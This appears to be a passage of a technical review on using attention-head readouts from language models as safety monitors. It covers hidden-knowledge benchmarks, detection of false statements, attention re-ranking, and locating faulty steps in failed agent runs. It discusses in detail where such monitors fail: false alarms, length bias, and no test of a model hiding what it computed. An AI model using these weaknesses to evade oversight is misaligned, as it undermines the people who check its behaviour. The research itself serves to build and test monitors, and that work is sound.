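| Benchmark | Llama-3-70B base, answer | Llama-3-70B base, head | Llama-3.1-70B base, answer | Llama-3.1-70B base, head | Llama-3.1-70B instruct, answer | Llama-3.1-70B instruct, head |
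|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 75.3 | 74.5 | 72.9 | 75.9 | 73.8 | 79.4 |
| CosmosQA | 82.0 | 87.6 | 88.9 | 91.3 | 83.4 | 94.7 |
| HellaSwag | 82.5 | 82.1 | 69.5 | 85.2 | 74.7 | 86.7 |
| HaluDialogue | 44.3 | 67.8 | 18.9 | 68.7 | 62.9 | 78.8 |

Across eight Llama 3 and 3.1 models and the four benchmarks, the head scored higher in 28 of 32 comparisons. It lost only in the two versions of Llama-3-70B, on MMLU and HellaSwag, by less than a point each time. The smallest Qwen model is a clearer exception, since its written answers sometimes scored higher than its best head. Tulchinskii and colleagues suspect that its training included many multiple-choice questions.

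The largest gap is on HaluDialogue, where Llama-3.1-70B base's written answers were right 18.9% of the time, barely above guessing, while its best head was right 68.7% of the time. The older Llama-3-70B base has almost the same head accuracy, 67.8%, but its written answers were right 44.3% of the time. The two models seem about equally good at choosing a reply, but the older one is better at writing the letter that matches its choice.

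The order of the options affects the heads too. Tulchinskii and colleagues shuffled the options and counted a question only if a method answered it correctly both before and after. On HaluDialogue, with Llama-3.1-70B base, this lowered the head's score from 68.7% to 56.3% and the written answer's score from 18.9% to 11.8%.

### Whether the model knows and does not say

Tulchinskii and colleagues interpret the gap as hidden knowledge, meaning that middle layers already contain the right answer but the model fails to carry it through to the output. That would be an attractive result for a safety monitor. But a model can also lose points because it handles the answer format badly, which would be a much less interesting explanation of the gap.

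*Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) separated these two problems with a very easy task. The researchers told each model that corn is yellow and asked what colour corn is. Every model could reply with the right colour every time. Some models did poorly when they had to give its letter instead, and the format was the only possible reason. The better models had almost no trouble with the letters but still got many MMLU and HellaSwag questions wrong, so the format can't explain every error.

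One such problem is a preference for certain letters. A method called PriDe estimates how much a model favours each letter and subtracts that from the model's answers. For Llama-3.1-8B base, Tulchinskii and colleagues report results with this correction and with worked examples in the prompt. The figures are again accuracy in percent.

| Benchmark | Answer, no examples | Answer with letter bias removed, no examples | Best head, no examples | Answer, five examples | Best head, five examples |
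|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 59.0 | 62.4 | 63.4 | 63.7 | 62.0 |
| CosmosQA | 80.6 | 84.7 | 84.0 | 86.1 | 85.4 |
| HellaSwag | 38.8 | 63.0 | 63.4 | 63.6 | 64.9 |
| HaluDialogue | 51.2 | 58.3 | 57.0 | 61.3 | 67.0 |

On HellaSwag, the head is 24.6 points ahead of the raw answer, but only 0.4 points ahead once PriDe removes the letter bias, so nearly all of the apparent hidden knowledge came from the model's preference for some letters over others. Giving the model five examples also closes most of that gap, and on MMLU and CosmosQA it puts the written answer slightly ahead. On HaluDialogue, however, the head still leads by nearly six points with five examples, and also removing the letter bias reduces that lead by only one point.

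PriDe doesn't always help. In the older Llama-2-7B it lowered the score on HaluDialogue from 21% to 3%, while the best head reached 37%.

After Tulchinskii and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on HaluDialogue, its written answers were right 92% of the time and its best attention head's choices were right 91% of the time. The head had also improved greatly, so the training taught the model the task and not only the format. But when they added one worked example to the prompt, accuracy fell to 47% for the written answers and only to 86% for the head. In that case, the head evidently chose correctly on many questions that the written answers got wrong.

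Cloze prompting can also recover much of this knowledge without looking inside the model. The experimenter gives the model the question without the list of options, then compares the probabilities it assigns to the text of each option as a continuation. In one comparison on four-option questions without examples, cloze prompting scored 52% on HellaSwag, against 38% for the QK-score, and was two or three points ahead on the other benchmarks. So a low score on lettered questions doesn't mean that only the attention heads hold the answer.

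For monitoring, the cases where the head and the written answer disagree matter more than the averages. Tulchinskii and colleagues counted these cases for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on outputs of DeepSeek-R1. Among the questions that exactly one of the two got right, the head was right 77% of the time on CosmosQA and 70% on HaluDialogue, but only 57% on MMLU and 53% on HellaSwag. On the last two, a disagreement would signal uncertainty but give a monitor little indication of which answer to trust.

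They also tracked the heads' choices through the layers of that model. When the model answered correctly, as many as 22 of the 28 heads in a late layer chose the right option. When it answered wrongly, no option won more than about half of the heads in any layer in the last third of the network. This looks more like a failure to fully settle on an answer than like a settled answer being overridden. Low agreement among the heads could therefore be a useful warning sign, though this depends on the layer. Just before the middle of the network, up to 25 of the 28 heads chose "I don't know", whether or not the model went on to answer correctly.

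The results show that a head can be more accurate than the output, especially when the output format causes errors. They are not evidence that a head would expose a lie, because none of these experiments gave a model a reason to hide what it had computed.

The results also provide little evidence about texts with nothing false in them. The benchmark offered "None of the above" as an option, but the right answer was always one of the four real options, so it never tested whether a head can indicate that nothing matches.

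In these prompts the question comes before the options, whereas in an attention readout it comes after them. Select-and-copy heads may therefore be responding partly to flags that the model stored in the options as it processed them.

The evidence that tuned models depend on these heads is also weaker. Setting the select-and-copy heads to zero reduced the base version of Llama-3.1-8B to near-chance accuracy. Accuracy also fell sharply in the instruct version and the DeepSeek-trained Qwen model, but sometimes no more than when the same number of random heads were disabled.

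### Falsehood or surprise

The false-sentence demonstrations might be explained by surprise instead of falsehood, because a false sentence often contains words that the model didn't expect. The usual measure of this is surprisal, $-\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$, which is large when the model gave a low probability to the token that came next. For example, "Christopher Nolan" is an unlikely continuation in a text about the director of *ET*. If the hidden state at the end of the sentence still reflects that surprisal, a head that attends to unexpected text would produce the same plot as a head that attends to false text.

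Some evidence already counts against the simplest version of this explanation, in which the heads attend to anything odd regardless of the question. The patching experiments changed only the query, and the attention moved between ordinary items such as a scooter and a peach. The sentiment examples are also evidence against it, since a complaint about a keyboard's battery life is not surprising in a review.

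It is harder to rule out that the heads detect implausibility rather than falsehood. The query after "Which of the above statements are false?" could match keys that encode "implausible", because implausibility and falsehood usually go together. The heads would then respond to the question but miss familiar errors, such as the claim that people use only ten percent of their brains, and flag strange truths, such as the fact that a day on Venus lasts longer than its year.

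The comparison with cloze prompting gives a hint about this, though only for select-and-copy heads. Cloze prompting directly measures how likely a text is. If the heads did too, they should score about as well on HellaSwag, where the most natural ending is usually right, but they scored 14 points lower. Tulchinskii and colleagues suggest that the heads depend more on facts and common sense than on how coherent a text is. However, the result would look much the same if the heads measured likelihood badly.

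Attention to a false claim can also vary when the question isn't about its truth. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts* (2026) uses prompts of the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?", so the answer doesn't depend on whether X is true. For the prompts with false claims, the experimenters measured the attention from the last token to the claim, averaged over all heads. In all ten models, the average was higher on the questions that the model answered wrongly, and the difference was statistically significant in nine. This analysis didn't compare false claims with true ones, so it doesn't show that falsehood attracts attention. But it does mean that a monitor needs a control before it can treat heavy attention to a sentence as an answer to the monitor's own question.

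### Asking the opposite question

The natural control is to keep the passage and change the question to "Which of the above statements are true?" If the heads respond to truth and falsehood, their attention should move from the false sentences to the true ones. If they attend to odd text whatever the question, their attention should stay on the false sentences.

The comparison can also correct the readout. Suppose a head's score for sentence $i$ is the sum of a part $m_i$ that depends on the question and a part $u_i$ that comes from surprise and doesn't. Under the two questions the scores are

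$$s_i^{F} = m_i^{F} + u_i, \qquad s_i^{T} = m_i^{T} + u_i,$$

and in the difference $s_i^{F} - s_i^{T}$ the surprise cancels. The logarithms of the attention weights differ by the same amount, apart from a constant that is equal for all sentences, so attention weights from one head are enough to rank them. The two questions should have the same number of tokens, so that the position encoding also stays the same.

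In the invented example below, the odd but true sentence has a surprise of 3 and the other two have none.

| Sentence | Score when asked for false statements | Score when asked for true statements | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary and true | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| Odd but true | 3 | 5 | −2 |
| False | 2 | 0 | +2 |

A monitor that used only the request for false statements would flag the odd but true sentence, while the difference identifies the false one. A head that responded only to surprise would have a difference of zero everywhere.

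None of the four published demonstrations tests both questions on the same passage. The closest evidence is a handful of examples from Sharma and colleagues with negated criteria, where the heads attended to the right items. The heads can evidently respond to a "not" in a question about a list, so it is plausible that they would pass the control. However, a statement's truth is harder to determine than an object's category.

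The plots for finding the odd one out suggest that the attention may respond to a sentence being unusual rather than false. Most sentences in the Sagan and *ET* passages are true, so the false ones are also the odd ones out. An experimenter could check this with a passage in which most sentences are false. If the attention follows falsehood, it should spread over the majority when the question asks for false statements.

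Asking the opposite question, which statements are true, can't show whether heads respond to falsehood or to implausibility. If the query for "false" matches implausible text, attention will still move when the question changes, and the heads will pass the test. Separating falsehood from implausibility requires passages that include familiar errors and strange truths alongside ordinary true and false statements. Failing the test would also be ambiguous. A model might attend to the false sentence under either question because it needs to find the exception before it can list the true statements, or because it attends to odd text whatever the question. An unrelated question about the same passage, such as which sentences mention a year, would help to distinguish these explanations.

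A detector can respond to the wording of a question, so this needs a separate check. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) describes a detector trained on 20 attention heads, with an AUROC of 1.000 on held-out data in five models. When the experimenters gave it retrieval questions with no context to retrieve from, it flagged every one, so it was responding to the phrasing. Using a filtered subset of the heads cut these false alarms to zero in the three Qwen models. In the two Gemma models, the false-alarm rate stayed at 100%, although the AUROC on held-out data was still 1.000.

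## Tests on document relevance

Researchers have tested attention readouts far more on relevance than on truth or harm, because relevance readouts are directly useful to search engines. In many search systems, a fast retriever picks perhaps 50 candidate documents from a large collection, and a slower, more accurate re-ranker puts them in order. A language model can re-rank documents by writing out a ranked list, but attention-based re-rankers take the order from the model's attention instead.

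The prompt lists the documents first and puts the search query last, so that every query token can attend to every document. The model processes the prompt once, and in the basic method it writes nothing. The score of document $d$ in head $h$ is

$$s_h(q,d) = \frac{1}{|q|}\sum_{t \in q}\,\sum_{j \in d} a^{h}_{t,j},$$

where $a^{h}_{t,j}$ is the attention weight from query token $t$ to document token $j$, and $|q|$ is the number of tokens in the query. The re-ranker adds up these scores over a chosen set of heads and sorts the documents by the total. The procedure is close to the one for false statements, except that it averages over all the query's tokens, while Sharma and colleagues read from the last token of the prompt only.

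The usual measure of success is nDCG@10. In its simplest form, a relevant document at rank $r$ in the top ten adds $1/\log_2(r+1)$ points, which is 1 for first place and 0.29 for tenth. The measure divides the total by the highest possible total, so a perfect ranking scores 100%.

### A comparison with current models

Yan, Murawaki and colleagues (2026) provide the best current comparison in *RE3RANK*. They used nine sets of questions about encyclopedia articles, novels and long chats, and gave every system the same 50 candidates per question. Their system, RE3RANK, uses two copies of a small Qwen3 model. The first copy reads the documents and the question and writes up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning. The second reads the documents, the question and the reasoning. Each document's score comes from the attention that two of the second copy's heads direct to it from the reasoning tokens, which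 replace the query tokens in the formula. They trained both copies on 38,000 questions with known relevant documents.

| System | How it ranks | Average nDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|
| Retriever alone | Similarity to the question | 70.3 |
| Qwen3-Reranker, 4B | Probability of "yes" for each document | 74.2 |
| ReasonRank, 32B | Written ranking after reasoning | 78.3 |
| QRRanker, 4B | Trained attention from the question | 79.1 |
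| RE3RANK, 0.6B | Trained attention from the reasoning | 79.7 |
| RE3RANK, 4B | Trained attention from the reasoning | 82.2 |
| GPT-6-luna | Written ranking | 83.6 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | Written ranking | 84.9 |

A 4-billion-parameter model whose ranking was read from its attention did better than a 32-billion-parameter model that wrote out its ranking. OpenAI's two models, given only a prompt asking for the ten most useful passages, did better than both.

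RE3RANK was much faster than the two OpenAI models, though they ran under different conditions. The 4B version took 0.81 seconds per question and the 0.6B version 0.26 seconds, while calls to the OpenAI models took 5.2 and 11.0 seconds on average. Yan and colleagues ran their own system on local hardware in batches of 50 questions, whereas calls to a remote service include delays unrelated to the ranking method.

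Yan and colleagues' system outperforms ReasonRank, which they interpret as a sign that writing out a ranking distorts the model's internal judgment. The two systems also differ in base model, size and training data, so this comparison can't show what caused the better performance.

### Subtracting an empty query

Chen, Jiménez Gutiérrez and Su started this method in 2024 with in-context re-ranking, which added up attention over all of a model's heads. Tran, Li and colleagues, in *Contrastive Retrieval Heads for Improved Attention-Based Reranking* (2025), explain that the main difficulty with this sum is that long documents have more tokens to receive attention, and some tokens, such as punctuation marks, attract attention regardless of the query.

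In-context re-ranking corrects for this by running the prompt a second time with "N/A" in place of the query. It then subtracts the second score from the first:

$$s_{\text{cal}}(q,d) = s(q,d) - s(\text{N/A},d).$$

It also filters out tokens with outlying scores. The second run takes little compute, because the documents come first in the prompt and the model can reuse the keys and values it has already computed for them.

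Tran and colleagues measured the effect on more than 4,000 queries chosen to be difficult, where the relevant document was at most a fifth as long as the longest irrelevant one. With all the heads of Llama-3.1-8B and no correction, the relevant document outscored the long one only 31% of the time. The correction raised this to 59%. With eight selected heads, it raised the figure from 58% to 69%. GPT-4 reached 67% when it wrote out a ranking. So the correction removes much of the length bias but leaves some. A monitor that adds up attention over the tokens of each sentence would need the same correction, or it would tend to flag long sentences.

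The empty query may also help with the no-match problem, because its scores can serve as a zero point. A document that gets no more attention under the real query than under "N/A" presumably doesn't match the query. Whether this works depends on how the attention sink behaves. The invented cases below reuse the four-sentence passage from the earlier worked example. Under "N/A", the sentences score 1.0, 1.2, 0.9 and 0.8 before softmax, and the sink scores 4.0.

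| Under the real question | Change in attention to each sentence, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Third sentence matches (score 3.5), sink at 4.0 | −1.3, −1.6, +30.7, −1.1 |
| Nothing matches, sink at 4.0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Nothing matches, sink at 3.0 | +4.7, +5.7, +4.2, +3.8 |

The first two rows show the pattern a monitor needs. In the third row, the head puts less attention on the sink with the real question than with "N/A", perhaps because the question gives it something to match. All four sentences therefore gain attention although none matches, and a monitor that flags any gain above zero would flag them all. A threshold of ten points would work here, but it would again be subject to the problem with text length.

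The re-ranking tests can't show which of these rows is realistic. nDCG depends only on the order of the documents, so it stays the same if every score rises by five points. Yan and colleagues also left out every question that had no relevant document among its candidates. A simple way to test this would be to remove the relevant documents from some of the lists and check whether the highest corrected score falls.

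Subtracting one run's attention weights from the other's has a smaller flaw too. If an odd phrase adds $u$ to a token's raw score under both queries, softmax multiplies the token's weight by $e^{u}$ in both runs, so the difference between the weights also grows by that factor. Subtracting the logarithms of the weights avoids this, and does the same when a monitor compares two opposite questions.

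### Choosing the heads

Most heads' attention is unrelated to a document's relevance, so including them adds noise. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, measured how much each head attends to documents that people have labeled relevant. They kept the 16 highest-scoring heads, or 32 in a 70-billion-parameter model, which is 1–2% of the model's heads. They needed only 70 labeled examples for one set of tests and 128 for another.

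They tested this choice of heads on BEIR, a collection of search tasks from areas such as medicine, finance and news, with the documents shuffled. In Llama-3.1-8B, 16 random heads scored 37.5, all heads together scored 42.8, and the 16 query-focused heads scored 47.5. Heads that earlier work had selected for copying words from the text into the answer scored 43.4.

Zhang and colleagues also disabled the top 32 query-focused heads in the same model, which then almost completely lost the ability to find a sentence hidden in a long text. Disabling the top 32 copying heads impaired this ability much less. The model evidently needs the query-focused heads to find information. This is better evidence than a high ranking score that their attention is related to the model's behavior.

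Selecting heads by their attention to relevant documents has a weakness, because a head can pay a lot of attention to a relevant document and even more to an irrelevant one. Tran and colleagues therefore score each head by

$$S(h) = \frac{e^{s_h(d^+)/\tau}}{e^{s_h(d^+)/\tau} + \sum_{d^-} e^{s_h(d^-)/\tau}},$$

where $d^+$ is the relevant document, the $d^-$ are irrelevant ones, and $\tau$ sets how sharply the score separates them. Suppose one head gives 30% of its attention to the relevant document and 50% to an irrelevant one, while another gives them 20% and 1%. The query-focused method prefers the first head. With $\tau = 0.1$, the contrastive score is 0.12 for the first head and 0.87 for the second.

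Tran and colleagues applied this to 1,000 questions and kept eight attention heads per model. Each question had one relevant passage and 49 irrelevant ones that a retriever had found similar to the question. The table shows average scores on 15 BEIR tasks with 40 candidates per query. The retriever's original ranking scores 49.1.

| Model | All heads | Query-focused heads | Contrastive heads |
|---|---|---|---|
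| Mistral-7B | 47.9 | 48.9 | 50.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.2 | 51.3 | 52.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 49.2 | 48.6 | 52.4 |
| Granite-3.2-8B | 49.1 | 50.0 | 51.0 |

The contrastive heads give the best ranking in every model, but they improve on the retriever by only two or three points. With all heads, Mistral-7B ranks the documents slightly worse than the retriever did.

The contrastive heads are mostly in the middle layers, so the model doesn't have to run all its layers. Removing the second half of the layers in Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B left accuracy almost unchanged and reduced latency by about 20% and peak memory by about 40%. On six of the BEIR tasks, contrastive heads in Qwen3-4B scored 45.8. Rankings written out by GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, both now old models, scored 46.0 and 41.7, and GPT-4 took much longer than the attention method.

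A more interesting result for monitoring is that the contrastive heads in Qwen3-4B respond to a change of criterion. Two BEIR tasks use a criterion other than ordinary relevance. In Quora, the goal is to find questions that mean the same as the query, and in ArguAna, it is to find counter-arguments to the query. With a general instruction to find relevant information, the heads scored 81.2 on Quora and 52.9 on ArguAna. When Tran and colleagues described the actual task in the prompt, the same eight heads scored 88.4 and 56.3. The change on ArguAna is small, though, and attending to documents on the same topic could account for most of the heads' score there.

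### Whether one set of heads is enough

A later comparison was less favorable to contrastive heads. In *Learning to Route Queries to Heads for Attention-based Re-ranking*, Tian, Mo and colleagues (2026) retested the earlier methods with 100 or 200 candidates per query instead of 40. They used 11 BEIR tasks and BRIGHT, a benchmark where finding the right document takes some reasoning. The results below are for Llama-3.1-8B.

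| Heads | BEIR | BRIGHT |
|---|---|---|
| All | 48.5 | 16.2 |
| Query-focused | 50.0 | 18.1 |
| Contrastive | 47.5 | 19.5 |
| Chosen for each query | 50.5 | 19.8 |

The contrastive heads do worse than using every head on BEIR but are the best fixed set on BRIGHT. The longer candidate lists may explain part of the disagreement with Tran and colleagues. The best heads for one kind of search are not always the best for another, so a monitor for harmful content shouldn't simply reuse heads chosen for answering trivia questions.

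The last row of the table shows the method Tian and colleagues propose. For each training query, they search a pool of the 64 best heads for a small set that ranks the documents well. They add one head at a time, up to about eight, and then try swapping heads in and out. A small network, the router, learns to predict this set from the query alone. The router gains only 0.5 points on BEIR and 0.3 on BRIGHT over the best fixed set. Written rankings from the much larger Qwen3-235B scored 18.8 on BRIGHT, below even the fixed contrastive heads of this 8-billion-parameter model. Tian and colleagues did not measure speed.

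Adding more heads provides little independent evidence, because they tend to make the same mistakes. The best head that Yan and colleagues found in Qwen3-4B, before any training, put 55% of the relevant documents in its top three. Of the documents that head missed, a typical other head caught only 8–9%, whereas the retriever caught 24%. Agreement among several strong heads is therefore weak evidence that they are right, and a monitor would gain more from adding a different kind of signal.

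### Training the heads

Methods that only select heads leave the model's weights unchanged. In *HeadRank*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) changed the weights to make the attention easier to read. They had noticed that documents in the middle of the list receive nearly identical scores, so the order among them is close to arbitrary.

Their training data consists of pairs of documents that differ by one grade of relevance, such as a 3 and a 2, for just 211 queries. If $\Delta$ is the score of the more relevant document minus the score of the other, the training minimizes

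$$-\log\sigma(\Delta) + \max(0,\, m-\Delta) - \alpha\Delta + \tfrac{\beta}{2}\lVert s - s_{\text{ref}}\rVert^2 + \gamma H(p) - \eta\,\text{Var}(s_{\text{mid}}).$$

The first three terms push the two scores apart, with a target margin of $m$. The fourth keeps the pair's scores $s$ close to the original model's scores, $s_{\text{ref}}$. The fifth penalizes the entropy $H$ of the score distribution $p$, which is high when the scores are similar. The last rewards variation among the scores in the middle of the list.

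Across 11 search tasks, HeadRank raised Qwen3-0.6B's average score from 41.1 with the best untrained heads to 44.6, and Qwen3-4B's from 44.7 to 46.7. In the 4B model, it moved 57% of the relevant documents in the middle of the list into the top quarter, but only 14% of the irrelevant ones. The smaller model can also stop early, at layer 16 of 28, and the larger one at layer 24 of 36. In latency measurements by Wang and colleagues, this gave a better trade-off between speed and accuracy than having the same models write out their rankings.

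The last two terms of the training objective are a problem for a monitor because they reward uneven scores whether or not the documents differ. A flat set of scores would be the natural sign that nothing in a text matches the question, but HeadRank's training discourages flat scores. Without these terms, however, the 0.6B model's score on Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into Google, fell from 43.3 to 38.6.

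Training also changes what we can learn about the model from its attention. In a control on RE3RANK, Yan and colleagues replaced the reasoning with other text and measured recall@3, the share of relevant documents that rank in the top three.

| Text from which the 4B model's attention is read | Recall@3, trained |
|---|---|
| Full reasoning | 76.7 |
| The question, moved to where the reasoning normally goes | 75.3 |
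| "Let me look through the retrieved chunks.", repeated | 74.5 |
| The question, in its usual place | 72.2 |
| Reasoning about a different question | 70.8 |

A sentence with no information about the question does better than the question in its usual place. Yan and colleagues explain that the hidden state at each of the sentence's tokens draws on everything before it, including the question and the documents, so the words themselves matter less. The same repeated sentence scored only 60.4 in the untrained model, so training taught the heads to turn these hidden states into relevance scores.

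This makes a trained re-ranker rather similar to a probe. It has learned from labels to extract relevance, and it expresses the result as attention. That is fine for a search engine. But a monitor is supposed to report what the original model would have judged, and training on labels can make the scores more accurate without making them reflect that judgment any better.

### The same model, read both ways

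The fairest way to compare attention with written answers is to take both from the same model, as two studies did, one by Zhang and colleagues and one by Wang and colleagues. For the written rankings they used RankGPT, which has the model sort a small window of documents at a time and moves the window through the list. Both studies took the attention scores below from query-focused heads without training the model. The two studies used different tasks, so only scores in the same row are comparable.

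| Model | Study | Written ranking | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | Wang and colleagues | 38.0 | 40.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Wang and colleagues | 41.2 | 41.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | Wang and colleagues | 44.9 | 44.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Zhang and colleagues | 39.0 | 48.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Zhang and colleagues | 43.6 | 44.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Zhang and colleagues | 46.3 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Zhang and colleagues | 51.9 | 50.1 |

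Within each model family, the advantage of attention shrinks as the models get larger, and in the largest model it becomes a small disadvantage. This is probably because small models are bad at writing ranked lists. Only 77% of the lists from Qwen3-0.6B were in a usable format, compared with 96% from Qwen3-4B. When Zhang and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B to rank all 200 documents at once, its average score was 38.4, the same as the retriever's, which suggests it mostly left the documents in the retriever's order.

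The multiple-choice tests showed a similar pattern. Much of the models' apparent hidden knowledge disappeared once they no longer had trouble with the answer format. In the document relevance tests, the main advantage of attention for large models is speed. Llama-3.1-70B needed more than 200 rounds of text generation per query to write its ranking, while the attention method needs one pass over the documents and a short second pass for the empty query.

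### Labels and the model's own judgment

Every score in this section measures agreement with labels, and another AI model produced some of those labels. For NarrativeQA, a set of questions about books and film scripts, Yan and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to label which passages were relevant, for both training and testing. RE3RANK's largest lead over QRRanker, 11 points, is on NarrativeQA, and some of it may come from learning to match GPT-5.4's labels. Without NarrativeQA, the 4B model's average lead falls from 3.1 points to about 2.1.

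A bigger problem for monitoring is that the labels describe the documents, not the model's judgments of them, so a faithful readout is marked wrong whenever the model misjudges a document. Choosing heads by their agreement with the labels makes this worse, because it favors any head that happens to be right when the model as a whole is wrong, and those heads don't help show what the model believes. The search by Sharma and colleagues avoids this bias because it chooses heads for their effect on the answer.

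A model can also find the right information and still answer incorrectly. Zhang and colleagues tested this with questions about long chat histories. The query-focused heads of Llama-3.2-3B ranked 86% of the relevant parts of the chat in the top ten, compared with 88% for those of Llama-3.1-70B. When each model then answered from its own top ten, the small model was right 49% of the time and the large one 63%. The small model's attention was a much better guide to where the evidence was than to whether the model would draw the right conclusion from it.

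Relevance is also a different judgment from truth. In one example from Wang and colleagues, the claim is that Jeb Bush's mother is Laura Bush, which is false. HeadRank ranks the article on Jeb Bush first, with much of the attention on the words "second son of", and the article on Barbara Bush, his actual mother, second. The labels mark only the first article as relevant, although the second is also useful for checking the claim. The heads attend to good evidence about the claim, but their attention would look much the same if the claim were true.

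## Tests on faults and harmful content

A safety monitor needs heads that attend to mistakes and harmful material, not only to relevant text. One test measured attention to mistakes, using records of AI agents that failed at a task. No published study appears to have appended a question about harm and scored where the heads then attended. The closest evidence is about heads that affect refusals and about attention to instructions that an attacker has hidden in a text.

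### Finding the step where an agent failed

An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser and sometimes sharing the work with other agents. When the final answer is wrong, developers want to know where the error began. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025; not the team that studied query-focused heads) presents Who&When, a benchmark of 184 transcripts of failed runs. In each transcript, human experts marked the decisive step, the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success.

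In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave these transcripts to seven small open models and asked which step caused the failure. For each attention head, they added up the attention from the last token to each step and took the step with the largest total as the head's prediction. They scored each head by how often its prediction matched the marked step on the training transcripts, and kept up to five of the best, which they call "locator heads". The procedure is close to the attention readout for false statements. The main difference is that they chose the locator heads using labels for the judgment they wanted to read, while the filter heads were chosen using lists of objects.

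They then tried to get the model to give the locators' answer. They looked for "writer heads", which add most to the logit of whatever step number the model gives, right or wrong. At test time they took the step with the most votes among the locator heads and changed the output $z_i$ of each writer head $i$ at the last token:

$$z_i \leftarrow z_i + \beta\, \frac{\lVert z \rVert}{\lVert v_i \rVert}\, v_i .$$

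Here $v_i$ is the direction that most raises the logit of the winning step number relative to the other step numbers, $z$ is the combined output of the heads, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the push. Zheng and colleagues call this grafting. Grafting needs labels to choose the heads, but it does not need labels for the transcript being tested.

The table shows how often each method identified the right step, in percent. The short transcripts average 9 steps and the long ones 29. "Best prompt" is the most accurate of three ways of asking the model. The probe reads the hidden state at the end of each step.

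| Model | Short: best prompt | Short: probe | Short: grafting | Long: best prompt | Long: probe | Long: grafting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | 23.8 | 36.5 | 38.1 | 10.7 | 25.0 | 28.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 20.6 | 44.4 | 33.3 | 17.9 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| Qwen 7B | 14.3 | 47.6 | 30.2 | 7.1 | 28.6 | 10.7 |
| Llama 1B | 20.6 | 36.5 | 34.9 | 3.6 | 21.4 | 21.4 |
| Llama 3B | 22.2 | 46.0 | 34.9 | 7.1 | 28.6 | 25.0 |
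| Gemma 1B | 14.3 | 42.9 | 23.8 | 3.6 | 17.9 | 21.4 |
| Gemma 4B | 11.1 | 44.4 | 22.2 | 7.1 | 21.4 | 17.9 |

Grafting beats the best prompt in all 14 comparisons, and the probe beats grafting in nine of them. The test sets are small. Every percentage is consistent with a set of 63 short transcripts or 28 long ones. At those sizes, Qwen 7B found 9 of the failing steps on the short set with the best prompt and 19 with grafting, while the probe found 30. On the long set, grafting found the failing step in only one more transcript than the best prompt did. A score near 30% has a margin of error of about 11 points on the short set and 17 on the long one.

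The table gives the model's answer after grafting, not the locator heads' vote, so the accuracy of the attention readout itself is unknown. It could be higher than the grafting score if the push was sometimes too weak to change a wrong answer, or lower if the model sometimes kept a right answer despite a wrong vote. Zheng and colleagues had to compute the vote to graft it, so they could report it without a new experiment.

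Within the Qwen family, grafting gets worse as the models get larger, falling from 38.1% to 30.2% on short transcripts and from 28.6% to 10.7% on long ones, while the probe improves. These are differences of a few transcripts, but they give no reason to expect grafting to work better in models as large as those in use today.

Asking a much larger model to find the faulty step works better than any of these methods. Zheng and colleagues also tested five commercial models, and the best scores were 52.4% on short transcripts, from GPT-5.6 Terra, and 39.3% on long ones, from Claude Opus 4.8. A developer who only wants to find the faulty step therefore has little reason to read a small model's attention. The readout has to be justified by what it shows about the model being read, and outsiders can't run it on the commercial models because it requires their weights.

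### How much of this is guessing

Zhang and colleagues, who built Who&When, calculate that a random guess names the right step in 19.1% of the short transcripts and 4.2% of the long ones. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) evaluate rules that ignore the transcripts' content. Always naming the first step is right for 16% of the short transcripts, and always naming the last is right for 12% of the long ones.

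With its best prompt, Qwen 7B scores 14.3% on the short transcripts, which is worse than random guessing. A model that scores below chance probably has a bias that lowers its score, such as favouring certain step numbers, and almost any change that reduced that bias would help. Grafting in a randomly chosen step instead of the locators' vote would raise Qwen 7B to about 19% if the graft always took effect. So nearly a third of its gain from grafting might not depend on information about where the error is. Zheng and colleagues do not report this control. On the short set, the two Gemma models end up getting only two or three more transcripts right than random guessing would.

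A head can also get a good locator score without responding to errors. A head that always attends to the last step would match the label in about 12% of the long transcripts. One that attends to every token equally would pick the longest step, which would raise its score if long steps contain more mistakes. The empty-query correction from document re-ranking could check for both with little extra compute.

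The labels also have problems. Zhang and colleagues' annotators were unsure about 15% to 30% of their cases. Naagarajan and Streif replayed 596 failed runs of customer-service agents and found a step that put the goal out of reach in only 11% of them. In most of the others the agent gave up early. The label conventionally marks the point where it stopped, but the fault is an omission, so there is no wrong step for a head to attend to. On three sets of such runs, always naming the last step is right 67% to 96% of the time. In the TRAIL benchmark, 81% of the traces have more than one marked error, so a head that attended to errors would have to divide its attention among them.

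One advantage of Who&When over the passages about Carl Sagan and *ET* is that its errors arose naturally. Planted errors can be much easier to find. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a linear model on little more than the words and letter sequences in each step. The model identified the faulty step in 90.9% of runs with planted errors, but in only 27.1% of naturally failed runs from a different benchmark. Planting an error evidently leaves traces in the wording that a detector can use without judging anything. A benchmark for false statements would need a similar baseline before anyone could conclude that the heads judge truth.

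Every Who&When transcript comes from a failed run and has a marked faulty step, so the no-match problem remains untested. This problem matters more for a monitor than for a search engine, because most of what a monitor checks will contain no serious fault.

### Heads that respond to harmful requests

Research on harm has mostly examined how models come to refuse rather than whether attention points to the harmful part of a text. In *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (2026), the experimenters follow each request with a question about whether it is harmful, worded so that the model should answer with acceptance when it is. They then strengthen or weaken certain heads and check whether the answer flips, so they judge the heads' influence by the model's verbal answer rather than by where the heads attend.

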